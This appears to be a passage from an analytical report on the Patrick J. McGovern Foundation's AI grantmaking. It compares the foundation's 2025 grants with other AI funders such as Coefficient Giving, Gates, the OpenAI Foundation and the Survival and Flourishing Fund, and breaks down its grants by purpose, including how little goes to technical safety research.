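How the foundation approves grants is also largely undisclosed. It accepts no unsolicited requests and chooses grantees through an "invitation-only, hypothesis-driven strategic process", according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Contact Us*. Nick Cain, the vice president for strategy and innovation, leads this work with a small grantmaking staff. The trustees might vote on each of the roughly 150 grants a year, only on the largest, or only on the overall budget. By contrast, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) reported that its board had approved 63 grants worth $42.3 million at its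 meeting on 5 June 2025, and described each one. The McGovern foundation publishes its grants in a database that it updates weekly, but its annual lists do not show who approved them or whether any trustees recused themselves.

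## How its funding compares with other funders of AI work

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation says it "ranks among the largest supporters of public-purpose AI globally", but it gives no ranking and names no other funder. The $500 million it cites includes large grants made before it turned to AI, so its yearly grants are a better measure. By that measure, the claim was plausible when the foundation made it in December 2025, but other funders have since promised far more money for the same kinds of work.

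### Why the published figures are hard to compare

A funder's assets indicate how much it could give, but not how much it gives to AI. Ford has an endowment of $16 billion, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. That is about ten times the McGovern foundation's, but Ford supports many other causes. Neither Ford nor the MacArthur Foundation appears to publish a yearly total for its AI funding.

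Total giving is also a weak basis for comparing AI funding, because it can include other causes. Coefficient Giving, a large US grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That sum covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. It committed $351 million to AI safety that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

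A pledge can be many times larger than the grants made so far. Humanity AI, a joint fund whose ten founding partners include Ford and MacArthur, announced a $500 million commitment in October 2025. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) shows that the pool had awarded little of this by the following May. Only $8 million of the $18 million had recipients, and the rest was for an open call that Humanity AI (2026) announced in September. The partners probably also count their separate grants towards the $500 million, so the pool's grants understate what they have given.

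Commitments are firmer than pledges but can still cover several years. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If the grant is counted in full when approved, it adds $68 million to one year's total, though Epoch would receive about $23 million a year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a different measure, the amount it recommends in grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommended grants, of which $9.7 million depends on recipients raising matching donations.

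Funders also define AI work differently. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis of the fund's grantees, estimates that 86% of its 2025 money, or about $29.5 million, went to AI. The share is approximate because the analysis sorted 89 organisations after a brief look at their websites. The McGovern foundation's AI total is also approximate. About 20 of its 149 grants for 2025, together worth $8 million to $9 million, have stated purposes that mention no form of AI. One gives $100,000 for work on more accurate oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Some of these projects may still use AI, so the foundation's AI grants that year totalled somewhere between $55 million and $63 million.

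### The latest figures

The Gates Foundation has made the largest new promise, to spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, September 2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company OpenAI, has promised at least $1 billion over about a year. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) says this will go to curing diseases, the economic effects of AI, "AI resilience" and other programmes.

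The OpenAI Foundation has announced at least $184.5 million in grants so far in 2026. It gave $9.5 million to complete the first round of its community fund and $50 million to 163 US nonprofits in a second round (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). More than $125 million is for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). The real total is higher because the $184.5 million excludes the foundation's Alzheimer's programme and a joint $50 million project with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services with AI.

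Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, does not appear to publish a yearly total for its AI funding. Its *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations* lists individual awards, including $10 million for research on AI and the humanities. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports public-interest groups, is one of the smaller funders. Its 2025 grants appear in *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026).

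In the table, an empty cell means that no comparable figure is available.

| Funder | Year | Grants or commitments | Pledge or forecast | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGovern Foundation | 2025 | $63.4 million | | Published list of grants | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field | Coefficient Giving |
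| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | | Over $1 billion | Commitments expected for the full year | Coefficient Giving |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34.3 million | | Recommended grants for all causes, some conditional | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | | $20–40 million | Estimate for all causes | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2025 | $40.5 million | | Unrestricted grants to US community groups | OpenAI Foundation |
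| OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | At least $184.5 million | At least $1 billion | Three sets of grants; the pledge covers about a year | OpenAI Foundation; OpenAI Foundation; Mahajan and Trefethen |
| Humanity AI | 2026 | $8 million | $500 million | First pooled grants; the pledge dates from 2025 | Mellon Foundation |
| Gates Foundation | 2026 | | At least $1 billion | Pledge for two years | Bishop |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2026 | | | Individual awards only | Schmidt Sciences |
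| Ford and MacArthur foundations | | | | AI grants outside Humanity AI | |
| European AI & Society Fund | 2025 | €2.4 million | | New grants | European AI & Society Fund |

### Is the foundation among the largest?

The claim is fairly accurate for 2025. The foundation's listed grants were more than 1.5 times the OpenAI Foundation's first round and nearly twice the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total. Humanity AI had not yet made its first pooled grants. Coefficient Giving committed over five times as much as the McGovern foundation gave, but for AI safety, which fits only loosely under "public-purpose AI". If the term covers all work to make AI safe for the public, the foundation ranked second to Coefficient Giving even in 2025.

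The most important missing figure is the Gates Foundation's 2025 spending on AI. A proper ranking would also have to include corporate funders such as Google.org, which pay for nonprofits' AI projects.

The foundation's position looks weaker for 2026. The Gates pledge, spread evenly, is $500 million a year, nearly eight times the McGovern foundation's listed grants for 2025, and it covers three areas in which the McGovern foundation also works. The OpenAI Foundation's two rounds of community grants support local nonprofits and journalism, which also overlap with McGovern's programmes. The McGovern foundation may still be one of the ten largest funders of this work, but it is no longer close to the top.

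Grant totals don't measure all of the foundation's influence. It also advises nonprofits and runs Fund.AI, a meeting on AI and philanthropy. The foundation says the meeting drew more than 150 foundations and "unlocked tens of millions in new investment" for nonprofits, but it does not say which funders gave that money or whether they would have given it anyway.

### What the 149 grants pay for

The 2025 grants fall into three groups by stated purpose. Governance grants mainly concern policy, rights, regulation or risks relating to AI, or public institutions' capacity to deal with it. Literacy grants fund teaching about AI and data or reporting on AI for the public. The third group covers everything else, mostly tools, datasets and help for organisations adopting them. A grant to a human rights group that uses AI to search court judgments is in the third group because it pays for a tool.

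| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Share of listed total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance, rights and risk | 24 | $10.7 million | 16.9% | $446,000 |
| AI and data literacy | 28 | $9.4 million | 14.7% | $334,000 |
| Tools, data and adoption | 97 | $43.4 million | 68.4% | $447,000 |

Digital Green, which received $600,000 to improve an AI advice service for small-scale farmers, is typical of the largest group. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights organisation, is a clear example of a governance grantee. It received $500,000 to make its AI Governance Lab a global hub for the subject.

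Other grants are harder to classify. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies received $1 million to design blueprints for AI centres that would help countries with less access to the technology. This counts as governance because it builds public institutions, but the centres may do more to spread AI than to regulate it. Leaving out this grant and three other doubtful ones reduces the governance group to 20 grants worth $8.9 million, or 14% of the total. Keeping all four and adding four grants from other groups that partly concern safe or responsible use raises it to 28 grants worth $12.4 million, or 20%.

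Together, the Aspen Institute, the Council on Foreign Relations and the UN office received 30% of the governance money. Much of the rest went to smaller groups, several of them in Latin America or Africa. The foundation's $10.7 million was more than Humanity AI's first round of pooled grants, so the foundation may matter more as a funder of public-interest governance than its overall rank suggests.

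### Overlap with technical AI safety research

None of the 149 grant purposes mentions technical AI safety research, which aims to make advanced AI systems behave as intended and to detect or contain them when they do not. The closest match is a $400,000 grant to the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, to help different sectors evaluate and reduce risks from large language models.

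Two other grants deal with harm from current products. Common Sense Media received $500,000 partly to assess the risks of AI products for young people, and Thorn received $400,000 for safeguards against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Together with the think tank's grant, these come to $1.3 million, or 2% of the listed total. Counting another $750,000 for tools to test health applications built on language models would bring the share to 3%. Some of the evaluation methods could be useful to safety researchers, but the grants aim at safer use of existing systems.

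In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That grant alone is two and a half times the total of all the grants on the McGovern foundation's 2025 list. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive people.

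In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $5 million for research into why advanced AI can behave unexpectedly and how people could oversee systems that exceed human judgment, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI*.

The funders also support mostly different organisations. None of the projects named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement is on the McGovern foundation's list for that year. But two McGovern grantees, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Council on Foreign Relations, each received $500,000 from Humanity AI. A third, CareMessage, which sends health messages to low-income patients, received money from the OpenAI Foundation.

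### Why the funders choose different problems

The McGovern foundation funds AI work because of concerns about power and access. In its 2025 announcement, it argued that the important question for the next decade is whether AI will concentrate power or strengthen public institutions and people's control over their lives. It expects the answer to come from classrooms, clinics, newsrooms and community groups, because societies keep shaping a technology after its invention through how they choose to use and govern it. On this view, a clinic that can test an AI tool before buying it, or a ministry that can write its own rules, depends less on a few companies. Devex describes the foundation as less interested in new technology than in helping communities and public institutions build AI that meets real needs.

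Coefficient Giving says that "transformative AI" may be only a few years away and that the world is not ready for it. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety organisations, adds that nobody has taken responsibility for some of the critical problems. Part of its case for spending quickly is that new organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money now more valuable than the same money in two years. Coefficient Giving is uncertain about its forecasts and says most of its work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took much longer.

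A supporter of the McGovern approach could accept all of this and still see little reason to copy Coefficient Giving. Another $10 million would add only about 1% to what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year, and its work is limited mainly by staff time. The McGovern Foundation has experience with nonprofits and public bodies but shows no sign of comparable expertise in alignment. Even if the technical research succeeded, good institutions would still be needed to decide who may use powerful systems and for what.

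One argument for the McGovern foundation to fund some AI safety work is that the field depends heavily on a few donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced its matching offers partly to attract other donors and make grantees more independent, and even a modest McGovern grant could help with both. Severe failures of advanced AI could also undo the gains from AI applications, and tools built around today's models may soon be outdated if progress continues at its current speed.

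Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, told Bishop that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. The McGovern foundation's grant list gives amounts and intentions but no results, so it doesn't show whether the applications improve people's health or income enough to justify more than two-thirds of the money. The Gates pledge also weakens the case for spending so much on applications, since a larger funder now supports much of the same work. No funder in the table supports public-interest governance on that scale, and shifting another $10 million a year to it would nearly double what the McGovern foundation spends on the subject.
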